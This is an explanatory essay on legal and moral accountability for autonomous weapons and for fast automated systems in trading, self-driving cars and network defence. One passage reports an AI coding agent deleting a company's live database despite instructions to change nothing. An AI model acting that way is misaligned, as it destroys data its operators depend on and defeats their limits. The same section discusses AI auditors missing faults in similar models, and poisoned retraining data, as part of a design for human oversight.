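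All six defences could be true at once. Together, the six people may have known enough to prevent the deaths, but a court cannot convict one of them based on their combined knowledge. A question from any one of them might have exposed the problem, but failing to ask it is at most negligence.

The engineer's case is harder still because of the time that has passed. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and the engineer may have written the code in peacetime, before anyone expected this one. A court would also have to decide whether the later choices of testers and commanders broke the chain of causation, which depends largely on whether the engineer could have foreseen the result. In practice, the company may also have changed hands. RCA won the Aegis contract in 1969, and General Electric had bought RCA by the time of the shootdown. Time alone is no defence, though, so someone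 who deliberately wrote software to attack ambulances would not become innocent because an army waited ten years to use it.

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally responsible if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, but the doctrine fits machines badly. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains that a robot cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires, so there is no crime for the superior to prevent, and punishing the robot would make no sense.

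That objection is correct, but it matters less than it seems to, because an officer who switches on a gun is using a weapon rather than commanding a subordinate, and can be directly responsible for that use. Command responsibility can still apply one level higher. An admiral who learns that captains are recklessly leaving the automatic mode on near airliners, and does nothing, might be responsible for their crimes if the court treats recklessness as sufficient for those crimes.

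### What a state owes when nobody is guilty

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under international law, a claimant has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it broke one of the state's obligations. Attribution is usually easy to show for a weapon that the armed forces use, since a state answers for all the acts of its forces. It hardly matters what the engineer's state of mind was or that the machine has none.

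The second part can be difficult because, if a crew took every feasible precaution and still made a reasonable mistake, the attack may not have violated the law of war, and then the state owes nothing. Enforcement is also weak. Families generally cannot sue a foreign state in an international court, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. *Accountability*, a chapter in a legal study of autonomous weapons, concludes that autonomy would not greatly affect the law of state responsibility, but that this law is unlikely to restrain violations sufficiently.

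Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655 in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, before any judgment, so no court established what had gone wrong. The United States expressed regret and paid $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, about $250,000 per victim, without admitting legal liability. The sum was about 6% of the price of a billion-dollar cruiser, so it is unlikely to have changed how the Navy bought its software.

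Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, has proposed an international system of "war torts" to make states pay more reliably. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation without convicting anyone of a crime. Crootof first proposed the system for autonomous weapons, which can cause serious violations that nobody intended. In a broader version from 2022, states would pay for civilian harm that their armed forces cause in war, whether or not the attack was lawful.

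In the case of the light aircraft, the families would have to prove only that the drone gun caused the deaths. They would not need to find out why a network's score had risen or which of the six people should have noticed. This is an advantage when the evidence is secret and the software is hard to interpret. The system would also give defence ministries a financial reason to reduce mistakes, if the payments were large enough.

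Human Rights Watch objects to no-fault compensation in general, arguing that paying victims is not the same as holding someone accountable. Under war torts, a rich state could treat civilian deaths as a running cost and never explain them. States would also have to agree to the system, and those that fight the most wars would have the least reason to. Compensation still seems worth having, because victims need it whether or not anyone is to blame, but an inquiry would also have to explain the error.

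### Why makers rarely have to pay

Relatives of some of the people on Flight 655 sued the US government and several companies that had worked on Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims. American law allows people to sue the government for negligence but excludes claims that arise from the combat activities of its forces "during time of war". The court held that the fighting in the Gulf counted as a time of war, although Congress had not declared one, and that the exclusion applied whether or not the Navy had been negligent.

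The court then extended this protection to the companies. It reasoned that Congress meant forces in authorised combat to owe no duty of reasonable care to those against whom they direct force. Making a manufacturer pay for a defective design would, in the court's view, reintroduce that duty indirectly. The claims therefore failed without a trial on whether the Aegis display was badly designed.

Makers also have the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* six days before the shootdown. A Marine co-pilot had drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. *Boyle* protects a contractor from a design-defect claim if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

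This makes some sense. If the Navy insists on a display without a rate-of-change indicator, it seems unfair to make the contractor pay for the Navy's choice, and the contractor would probably add the cost to its next bid anyway. But the third condition covers only known dangers, so a company that tests its classifier less has less to disclose. The defence is also hard to apply to learned software. The Navy may specify that a network must recognise 95% of drones, but it does not approve each of the weights that determine what the network classifies as a drone, so a court could reasonably find the specification too imprecise to protect the maker.

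Even without these protections, families would struggle to prove a defect. Human Rights Watch notes that complex software makes a fault hard to demonstrate, that there may be no comparable weapon to use as a benchmark, and that a civilian's death does not by itself prove a defect. Most victims of war also could not afford the lawyers and technical experts. When courts dismiss these cases early, the greatest loss may be evidence, because a civil trial can force a company to hand over internal documents that outsiders would otherwise never read.

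### The dispute over whether machines widen the gap

Human Rights Watch concludes from these obstacles that fully autonomous weapons would leave nobody responsible for many unlawful deaths, and that states should therefore ban them. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law in Copenhagen, rejects this argument and expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. Marta Bo quotes and answers Heller's argument about accountability in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*.

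Heller points out that the law already leaves many deaths unpunished. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. So a gap in accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists. Heller expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, and therefore expects fewer unpunished deaths.

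"Larger" can refer here to the number of wrongful deaths for which no one could be convicted, or to their share of all wrongful deaths. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians in a year, and courts could convict someone for 10 of those deaths. Machines then replace the soldiers and wrongly kill 40, but courts could convict someone for only one. The number of deaths for which no one could be convicted falls from 90 to 39, while their share rises from 90% to 97.5%.

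| | Soldiers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful deaths | 100 | 40 |
| Deaths for which a court could convict someone | 10 | 1 |
| Deaths for which nobody could be convicted | 90 | 39 |
| Share of deaths with no possible conviction | 90% | 97.5% |

By Heller's measure, the gap has shrunk from 90 deaths to 39. But the share of deaths that go unpunished has grown, which is closer to what worries Human Rights Watch. If the choice were simply between 100 deaths and 40, it would be hard to justify 60 more deaths for the sake of nine more convictions. But the figure of 40 depends partly on how careful people are, and they may be less careful if they know that nobody can be punished. The figures are invented, and Bo doubts that anyone could supply real ones, because armies lack good statistics on their own mistakes.

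Bo's main reply is that the existing gap is no more inevitable than the new one. It exists partly because the law focuses on intended harm and partly because governments have shown little will to investigate unintended harm. Calling a death a "mistake" can also hide a failure of the whole targeting process, in which each person can blame someone else. Bo would rather fix the law for both soldiers and machines than use its present weakness as a benchmark.

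She also thinks it artificial to compare human errors with machine errors, because armies mostly use humans and machines together. One example is Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. A source told the magazine +972 that they spent about 20 seconds on each marked person, mainly to check that the target was male. If a marked person turned out to be a civilian, it would be difficult to say whether a human or a machine had made the error.

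Bo therefore thinks courts will have to look at the whole system, including programmers and perhaps the lawyers who reviewed the weapon. She expects them to rely less on intent and more on whether the accused understood the risk, and to hear more cases about people who failed to supervise or stop a machine. She also fears that courts will blame the nearest operator, a pattern Elish calls the moral crumple zone. These are predictions, because when Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

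Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends comparing machines with people. Heller argues that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon should have to show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same kind of combat. Heller thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. Heller's reply does not answer Bo's points about criminal law.

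Heller seems right that an accountability gap alone does not justify banning a weapon that saves civilians. A gun that fires at missiles over open sea creates very few cases for a court to consider. But Bo is right that the failure to punish careless soldiers is a poor reason to tolerate carelessness with software. A crime of recklessness would help with both, though it would not cover people who never considered the risk.

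### Records that connect a shot to a decision

Whatever the legal test, a court or inquiry has to find out who knew what. For the light aircraft, it would need at least the following.

| Record | Contents | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Each software version, who released it and which weapons ran it | Whether the gun was running the retrained network |
| Threshold choices | The value, who approved it, the alternatives and the reason | Whether anyone had considered light aircraft |
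| Test results | All trials, including failures, and the recordings used | Whether testers had seen the higher score |
| Activation log | Who switched the gun on, where, for how long and on what information | Whether the captain knew about the aircraft |
| Engagement data | Sensor readings, scores and the operator's actions, with times | Whether the operator could have stopped the gun |

A modern defence ministry probably has most of these records, but connecting them is harder. An approval should name the exact software version it covers. Engineers can identify that version reliably with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the software that changes if anyone alters even one of the network's weights. If the fingerprint in the activation log differs from the one in the approval, the crew was using unapproved software.

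A drone that explodes on its target usually destroys whatever it has recorded, but its users can store a copy of its software, target list and operating limits before launch. That copy would show what they had programmed the drone to look for, though not what its sensors detected. Someone outside both the unit and the company that made the drone should hold the copy, because both have a reason to discard embarrassing records.

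Records can also make people less frank. An engineer who expects written doubts to be used as evidence may stop recording them. Civil aviation deals with this by separating safety investigations from those that assign blame. Armed forces could similarly make facts such as versions, settings and test results available to every inquiry, while protecting candid opinions from use in disciplinary cases.

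None of this helps if investigators do not examine how the system was designed. According to Ding, they tend not to, because they are usually military officers who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. An investigator of the Vincennes incident could have asked RCA why the display had no rate-of-change indicator, and a more complete archive would have made the answer easier to find.

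### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows how much investigators can establish without the attacker's records. The strike killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was one of about six Molniyas, which resemble small model aeroplanes. They carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none was transmitting. Each apparently used an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars.

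The drone's computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and examine its code, which they said showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognise. They believe an operator set only the destination and left the drone to pick out a propane tank there by itself. The drone hit a wall short of its target and spread shrapnel through the area, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

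This evidence comes from one side in a war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. If the account is accurate, it answers more of the legal questions than one might expect.

A prosecutor may not need to answer Castellanos-Jankiewicz's question of who intended the deaths, because intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object is a war crime under the ICC's statute even if the weapon misses and kills nobody. The operators reportedly chose a petrol station in a city, and petrol stations are civilian unless they make an effective contribution to military action, for instance by fuelling army vehicles. The court would have to establish what this one was used for and what the operators believed about it. If they thought it supplied the army, the prosecutor would have to disprove that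 belief or show that they knew the expected harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. These ordinary questions about choosing a target would be much the same if a pilot had steered the drone.

The people who trained the drone also look more exposed to prosecution than the engineer in the light aircraft example. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so the people training them were probably working during the war and may have known where the army would use them. If the code does single out propane tanks, somebody decided to train the drone to attack an object that is usually civilian. A prosecutor would still have to prove that those people knew of the intended attacks and contributed to them.

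The collision with the wall is a separate matter. If earlier drones had often hit buildings and the team kept launching them into a city, that would be strong evidence of recklessness, though the ICC normally requires more than recklessness. If this was the first such failure, it may have been an accident in an attack that was already unlawful for other reasons. Only the Russian test results could show which it was.

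Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build these systems to be liable, and notes that the UN expert group's report gives them no responsibility. Liability seems reasonable for whoever trained the targeting software, but much less so for the chip's maker. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, although buyers can get it through resale markets. To hold Nvidia liable, a court would have to find that the company knew, or should have known, where particular modules were going and could have stopped them.

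Makers of AI models may learn more about their users than chipmakers do, and a supplier that can see what its customers are building can hardly claim not to know. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped a Russian group that was using Claude to write and test software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones. No public evidence connects that project with the July strike.

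Ukraine joined the ICC in January 2025, so the court can try Russians for war crimes committed there even though Russia is not a member. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian figures over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, which shows prosecutors are willing to pursue those who order attacks as well as those who carry them out. The court has no police force, so it depends on states to make arrests.

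Russia itself is responsible if its forces carried out an unlawful attack, and no claimant would have to identify the operator or explain the code. The families can submit claims to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. The register records claims but does not pay them, and Russia has not agreed to provide the money. The captured computers may show what the drones were built to attack. Investigators would need an activation log, a witness or an intercepted message to identify who launched the drone that killed three people.

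## Fast automated decisions in markets, vehicles and computer networks

When an automated trading system goes out of control, a financial regulator can fine the firm for not having proper controls in place beforehand, even if everyone there meant well, whereas a criminal court judging an attack on the wrong target usually has to establish what somebody was thinking. British law on self-driving cars takes a similar approach to the regulator's, and a cybersecurity researcher has proposed one for defending computer networks. Machines in all three fields act faster than people can follow, so these fields offer some evidence on whether it works to hold people accountable for decisions made at the design stage.

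### Limits that apply before an order leaves the firm

Stockbrokers' computers send orders to exchanges in fractions of a second. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to set limits in advance and reject orders that exceed them. Some limits cap the money at risk, for each customer and for the whole firm. Other checks catch probable mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders with an unreasonable price or size. The broker must write down its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

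The European Union's requirements are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 19.7.2016* (2016) requires a firm to test a trading algorithm away from the live market. Someone designated by senior management must authorise its use and every substantial update. The firm must record every change to the software, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. It must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once ("kill functionality") and to trace each order to a particular algorithm and trader.

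Several of these requirements resemble the operating limits on a weapon. For instance, the system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated trades and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Alerts must reach the monitoring staff within five seconds, and regulators must be able to contact those staff at any time. A firm that buys its software from a supplier remains fully responsible for complying. American law, by contrast, largely shields weapon makers from civil claims without making the armed forces liable instead.

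### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares and was subject to the market access rule when it lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

The trouble started in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move had broken it, but this caused no harm while nobody used it.

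In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the order marker, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. An order with the flag would now run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

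From about 8:01 on the morning the programme started, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to send orders with no working counter to stop it.

Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

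In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic cut-off at the limit could have acted within about a second. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to intervene and made the problem worse. If a machine acts too fast for people to approve each step, they will often be too slow to stop it, so the stop may also have to be automatic.

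### What the SEC punished

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said it was the first case under the market access rule. Most of the charges concerned missing safeguards. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, no firm-wide limit that could block orders, no written procedure for a second person to check new code, and no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. The penalty also covered some of the trading itself, because Knight had mislabelled many short sales and had not arranged to borrow the shares.

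The SEC called these violations wilful, which in American securities law means only that a person with a duty "knows what he is doing". The SEC did not have to show that anyone intended the loss or knew they were breaking a rule. Having to prove such intent or knowledge makes it very hard to convict an engineer over a wrong engagement.

The order also does not name the technician. The Army board in the 2003 Patriot case wanted to reprimand the officer nearest to the mistake, but the SEC treated the missed server as a sign that Knight lacked a procedure for catching such mistakes. The SEC's approach seems fairer and more useful, since another technician would eventually have missed a server too.

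No Knight executive paid a penalty. The chief executive had signed the annual certificate five months before the failure. The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that it complied, and the SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. A required signature does not ensure that the person signing has checked whether the controls work. Knight's reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

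Knight's fine was less than 3% of its loss, so the loss was probably the stronger deterrent. Some other investors got worse prices that morning and some got better ones. Knight bore most of the cost of its mistake, whereas a wrong military engagement mainly harms the people it hits.

### Warnings that a trader can dismiss

A limit gives little protection if the person it is meant to restrain can override it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up with hundreds of warnings about the rest, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Prices fell briefly across Europe, most sharply in the Nordic countries. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

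After that crash, the EU's markets authority, ESMA, and national regulators reviewed firms' controls and found them often inconsistent and "not always robust". ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes between soft and hard blocks. Traders may override a soft block, which is a warning, but they may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless risk and compliance staff have first helped to review the limit behind it. ESMA also recommends that firms consider new tests whenever they retrain a learned component, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a large untested change.

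American enforcement has continued, though penalties can be small. In 2026 the exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities (USA) $85,000 over weak controls at the firm and at Cowen, a broker it had absorbed. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* dates the failings from November 2021 to April 2026. Until July 2025 the firm had no adequate system for recording and reviewing traders' decisions to override soft blocks.

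One control compared the size of an order with the average number of the company's shares traded each day. *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which describes the same settlement without naming the firm, reports that the firm had set the limit at 500% of that average. A trader could therefore mistakenly order almost five times as many shares as the whole market usually traded in a day without triggering the control. The firm later lowered the limit to 30%. The predecessor firm had settled with four regulators in September 2023 over some of the same faults and told them that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but it had not done so. The total fine for this case and a similar one was $225,000.

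Neither account mentions a trade that went badly wrong. The exchange fined the firm for setting its limits badly, which is a clear example of design-time accountability. But the faults lasted more than four years and continued after an earlier settlement, and the fine was less than many traders' salaries. The rule lets regulators act before a disaster, but firms may ignore it if the fines are trivial.

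### Halting the whole market

Exchanges have their own preset rules because one broker's controls cannot stop a panic among thousands of brokers. In the United States, all stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop for another 15 minutes at 13% and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020. Similar rules pause trading in a single company's shares if their price moves too far within a few minutes.

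*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls AI companies, points out that writing such a rule while everyone is calm means nobody has to make the decision in a panic. The rule can still be a bad one. In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two levels were so close that investors apparently rushed to sell after the first halt, before the second could stop them. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

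China's regulator found the mistake within a week, because prices moved a lot that week and everyone could see the result. A navy might keep an equally bad rule in its ships' computers for twenty years without facing an attack that would expose it.

### Who is the driver of a self-driving car

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with who is responsible for a machine's decisions. A company must get government authorisation to sell a car as self-driving, and the car must be able to drive safely and legally without a person watching the road. The Act requires the government to set safety principles that would make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Heller proposes a similar test for autonomous weapons.

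The company then becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" and is responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge", who generally commits no offence if the car speeds or jumps a red light while driving itself. That person is still responsible for things like insurance and roadworthiness.

Suppose such a car fails to recognise a cyclist at a junction and injures her. Under an earlier law from 2018, the car's insurer pays the cyclist and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. She does not have to prove that the software was defective. The regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation, which would affect every car with the same software. Separate inspectors investigate to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. If the company hid safety information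 from the regulator, it committed a crime, and senior managers who agreed to hide the information may have done so too.

A car may also prompt the user to take over. The Act treats the user as the driver again only after a transition period, which must be long enough for someone who was not watching the road to get ready. A Patriot crew with ten seconds to question a computer's classification had no such protection.

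The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it has yet to take effect because its main provisions depend on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government planned to complete the system in the second half of 2027, with pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. On that timetable, no owner of a private car in Britain can yet rely on the new immunity. The Act is therefore evidence that a legislature can assign responsibility in advance, but not yet that the assignment will work after a fatal crash.

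### Approving network defences that can be undone

People who defend computer networks also have too little time to approve every action. If an intruder is copying files, waiting ten minutes for a manager may let the intruder steal them. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes moving the human decision earlier. An accountable person approves an "action envelope", a class of actions that the machine may take on its own within set bounds. The organisation must be able to undo each of these actions within a time it can tolerate. A supervisor can stop the machine, and people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. Any other action has to wait for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine may not take it.

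The system may block a suspicious internet address without human approval if the block expires automatically. It may disconnect an important server without approval only if the organisation has tested that it can restore the connection automatically. Retraining the model that detects attacks always needs human approval, because an attacker may have planted examples in the new data. Only a person may widen the limits on what the system can do without approval, and the organisation records who did so.

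Auditing a sample of decisions can reveal a system's error rate with far less work than checking every one. Suppose a system blocks 2,000 addresses a day, 1% of them wrongly, and each block lasts ten minutes. Twenty legitimate users a day then lose access for ten minutes each. Checking every block for three minutes would take 100 hours a day, whereas checking 100 blocks would take five hours and turn up about one mistake. Over a few weeks, the auditors would learn the error rate fairly well and could tighten the rule. Their checks would come too late to help most of the wrongly blocked users, but those users would regain access after ten minutes anyway.

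Ghanem also describes an AI coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. The instructions did not prevent the damage, but the company was able to undo it by restoring the data from a backup.

An AI system that audits another may overlook the same faults if the two are built on similar models. Ghanem suggests measuring this by comparing how often the auditor misses the audited system's faults with how often it misses faults from elsewhere. If it misses 30% of the audited system's faults and 10% of the others, the ratio is three, and its clean reports on that system deserve much less trust than its general record would justify.

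This regime is an untested proposal, and Ghanem reports no new experiment. When there are very many actions, auditing a sample could plausibly catch more errors than approving every one, but this prediction has not been tested.

Ghanem limits the framework to software and notes that physical systems, whose effects often cannot be undone, need separate treatment. Applying the framework to a ship's gun shows why. Its table of autonomy levels would allow a machine to act within an envelope if time is short and either the action can be undone or an independent check is reliable. A gun with a very reliable second sensor might pass that test. The definition of the envelope is a safer guide for weapons than the table, because it requires the action to be reversible, and nobody can undo the destruction of an airliner.

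### Why these regimes are easier to run than a war

| Condition | Markets | Road vehicles | Networks | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator with access | Yes | Yes, under the 2024 Act | Depends on the industry | Mostly the armed forces themselves, in secret |
| Frequent feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | On harmless traffic, but rarely on attacks |
| Insurance or compensation | Firms bear many of their own losses | Insurers pay victims | Partly | At the state's discretion |
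| Reversible harm | Mostly, with money | Not deaths or serious injuries | Often | Hardly ever |
| No enemy shaping the inputs | Manipulation happens, but is illegal | Mostly | No | No, and deception is often lawful |

None of the civil fields meets all five conditions, but each compensates for those it lacks. A car can kill someone, but millions of journeys reveal its faults and insurers pay its victims. Although network defenders face enemies every day, they can reverse many of the mistakes an attacker tricks them into making. In war, a crew may face its first real attack while the enemy is deceiving its sensors, and the result of an error is permanent.

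The law also treats deception differently in markets and in war. A trader who places fake orders to mislead other firms' computers commits an offence, and regulators can trace the orders and prosecute. In war, ruses such as decoys and false radar signals are generally lawful, and no regulator will punish an enemy for finding a weakness in a classifier. Pretending to have protected status in order to kill an opponent is unlawful.

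In war, an automated system also often cannot be stopped safely. Knight would have lost little by disconnecting its router, and a self-driving car that cannot cope can usually pull over. But a ship that switches off its automatic defence during a missile attack may sink. If an enemy learns that a gun pauses after three engagements, it can send three cheap drones ahead of a missile. Armed forces therefore cannot simply adopt the EU's rule that a system must switch itself off after a set number of repetitions.

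### What armed forces could copy

Militaries could immediately start double-checking new software by having a second technician confirm that every launcher has the approved version. A change log like the one the EU requires would give an inquiry much of the version history it needs. Neither measure would require militaries to publish anything or delay firing.

Punishing people for missing controls before anyone dies is more ambitious but also possible. An inspector could board a warship, find that its automatic mode has no written time limit, and report the captain. American military law already allows punishment for negligent dereliction of duty. That law would not cover the contractor or the officials who bought the system, so the inspector would also need the power to suspend a weapon's approval across the fleet. The inspector would have to be independent of the office that bought the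 weapon.

Hard blocks would work for some decisions. A navy could prevent an operator from extending automatic fire to objects at airliner height without the captain's approval. It could make other limits soft, so that the crew can override them during a large attack, and require a review of every override afterwards. Where a hard block would leave the ship defenceless, the navy would have to accept the greater risk of error that comes with a soft limit.

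The British approach to drivers could protect operators from unfair blame. A navy could promise not to discipline a crew that used a weapon within its approved limits, and instead hold the approving office accountable for the machine's errors. This would remove much of the incentive to blame the operator. It could not protect the crew from prosecution for war crimes, because a state cannot cancel its duties under international law by changing its own rules. It would also have little effect if the approving office, the buyer and the investigators all answered to the same minister, who wanted the matter closed.

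Governments could also pay victims as promptly as British insurers will have to, for instance through the war torts Crootof proposes. Insurance premiums would be harder to copy, because wrong engagements are too rare to price the risk well. A ministry could instead charge each payment to the budget of the weapon programme involved, so that the people able to prevent the next mistake bore at least some of the cost.

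Militaries could not copy the market-wide halt, because it requires an authority over both sides. They also could not get such frequent feedback, and they cannot undo most of the damage their weapons do.

Part of a ship's defence is reversible, though. A crew can turn the ship, jam a missile's radar or release decoys, and these measures usually do little lasting harm if the supposed missile turns out to be an airliner. A captain could therefore approve them for automatic use against a much wider range of objects than gunfire. But the effects of one ship's action depend on the rules in use on nearby ships. In 1991 the Missouri released chaff as a decoy, which was harmless in itself, but the Jarrett's gun fired at it.

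## Whether deciding in advance is enough

Some people would object to a navy's automatic guns even if the navy tested every software update, kept full records and compensated its victims promptly, because nobody judged the particular target before the guns fired. Several lawyers reply that a careful decision made beforehand is enough. Their opponents reject this for any weapon that may kill people. The ICRC thinks the answer should depend on the target and the setting.

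### The case for a calm decision

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman hold that a weapon should be judged morally by how reliably it keeps to the law of war, not by whether a person or a machine makes the last choice. People who write a rule in advance can study data, take legal advice, test the result and change their minds. A soldier under fire can do little of this and may be frightened, exhausted or angry. On this view, the machine carries out a judgement that people made when they were best able to make it.

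Anderson and Waxman also object to a ban on moral grounds. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they admit that nobody knows how much automation might reduce the harm of war, but argue that "it would be morally wrong not to seek such gains". They would rather states gradually develop codes of conduct from existing law.

Michael Schmitt, another American law professor, argued in 2013 that someone can be responsible for a shot that nobody controlled, because people decide how to program the weapon and when to use it. He thought commanders could make part of the proportionality judgment in advance by setting a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. The weapon would hold fire whenever its estimate of civilian harm exceeded that maximum. If commanders set the maximum cautiously, the weapon would seldom make an unlawful attack, though it would sometimes pass up a lawful one.

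The record of human judgement under pressure helps their case. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, gives examples from Afghanistan, where misidentified targets accounted for many civilian casualties. In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people who seemed to be digging on a nearby ridge, one apparently with a weapon on their back. Enemy fighters had attacked the post every day for a week, and the commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed a girl and wounded four others, aged 6 to 17, who had been cutting grass with sickles. Soldiers also mistake each other for the enemy. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties.

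American and allied forces in Afghanistan reduced such mistakes by making more decisions in advance. From 2009 they studied what normal daily life looked like in an area before an operation, and placed snipers so that troops would need artillery and bombs less often. Civilian casualties fell, and neither the missions nor the soldiers' safety appeared to suffer. CNA thinks a key reason was that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure.

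The soldiers' example is probably the best evidence that advance judgement works, but they still decided whether to take each shot. It supports better preparation and gives little evidence on whether the last decision can be removed. People who decide in advance are also calmer but have less information. Nobody planning the defence of the Kunar post could have known who would be on the ridge that day, and a machine could have spared the girls only if it could tell a sickle from a rifle.

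People sometimes stop an attack for a reason nobody planned for. In February 2010, the crew of an American drone watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours and reported them as a threat. Image analysts had told the crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground never heard this. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots then noticed people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear, and stopped firing. A machine given the same false information would also have attacked, and it would have stopped only if someone had thought beforehand to include clothing in its rules.

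### Comparing human and machine errors

CNA suggests that states compare how often weapons hit the wrong target with and without autonomy. If autonomous weapons make fewer such errors, using them may count as a "feasible precaution" under Additional Protocol I. Armed forces might then have a legal duty to use them, which goes well beyond Anderson and Waxman's claim that their use is permitted.

A fair comparison between people and automatic weapons requires that both have the same kind of target and the same information. The errors in Afghanistan, like those in Arkin's survey of soldiers, happened on land among civilians, so comparing them with the record of automatic weapons at sea and in the air would unfairly favor the machines.

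It is also often unclear whether to count an error as the human's or the machine's. CNA lists a Patriot battery's shooting down of an American F-18 in 2003 as an example of human fallibility, because the operator ordered the launchers to ready without checking the track. An early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly. But Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, so the pilot's death could also be counted as the result of a machine error.

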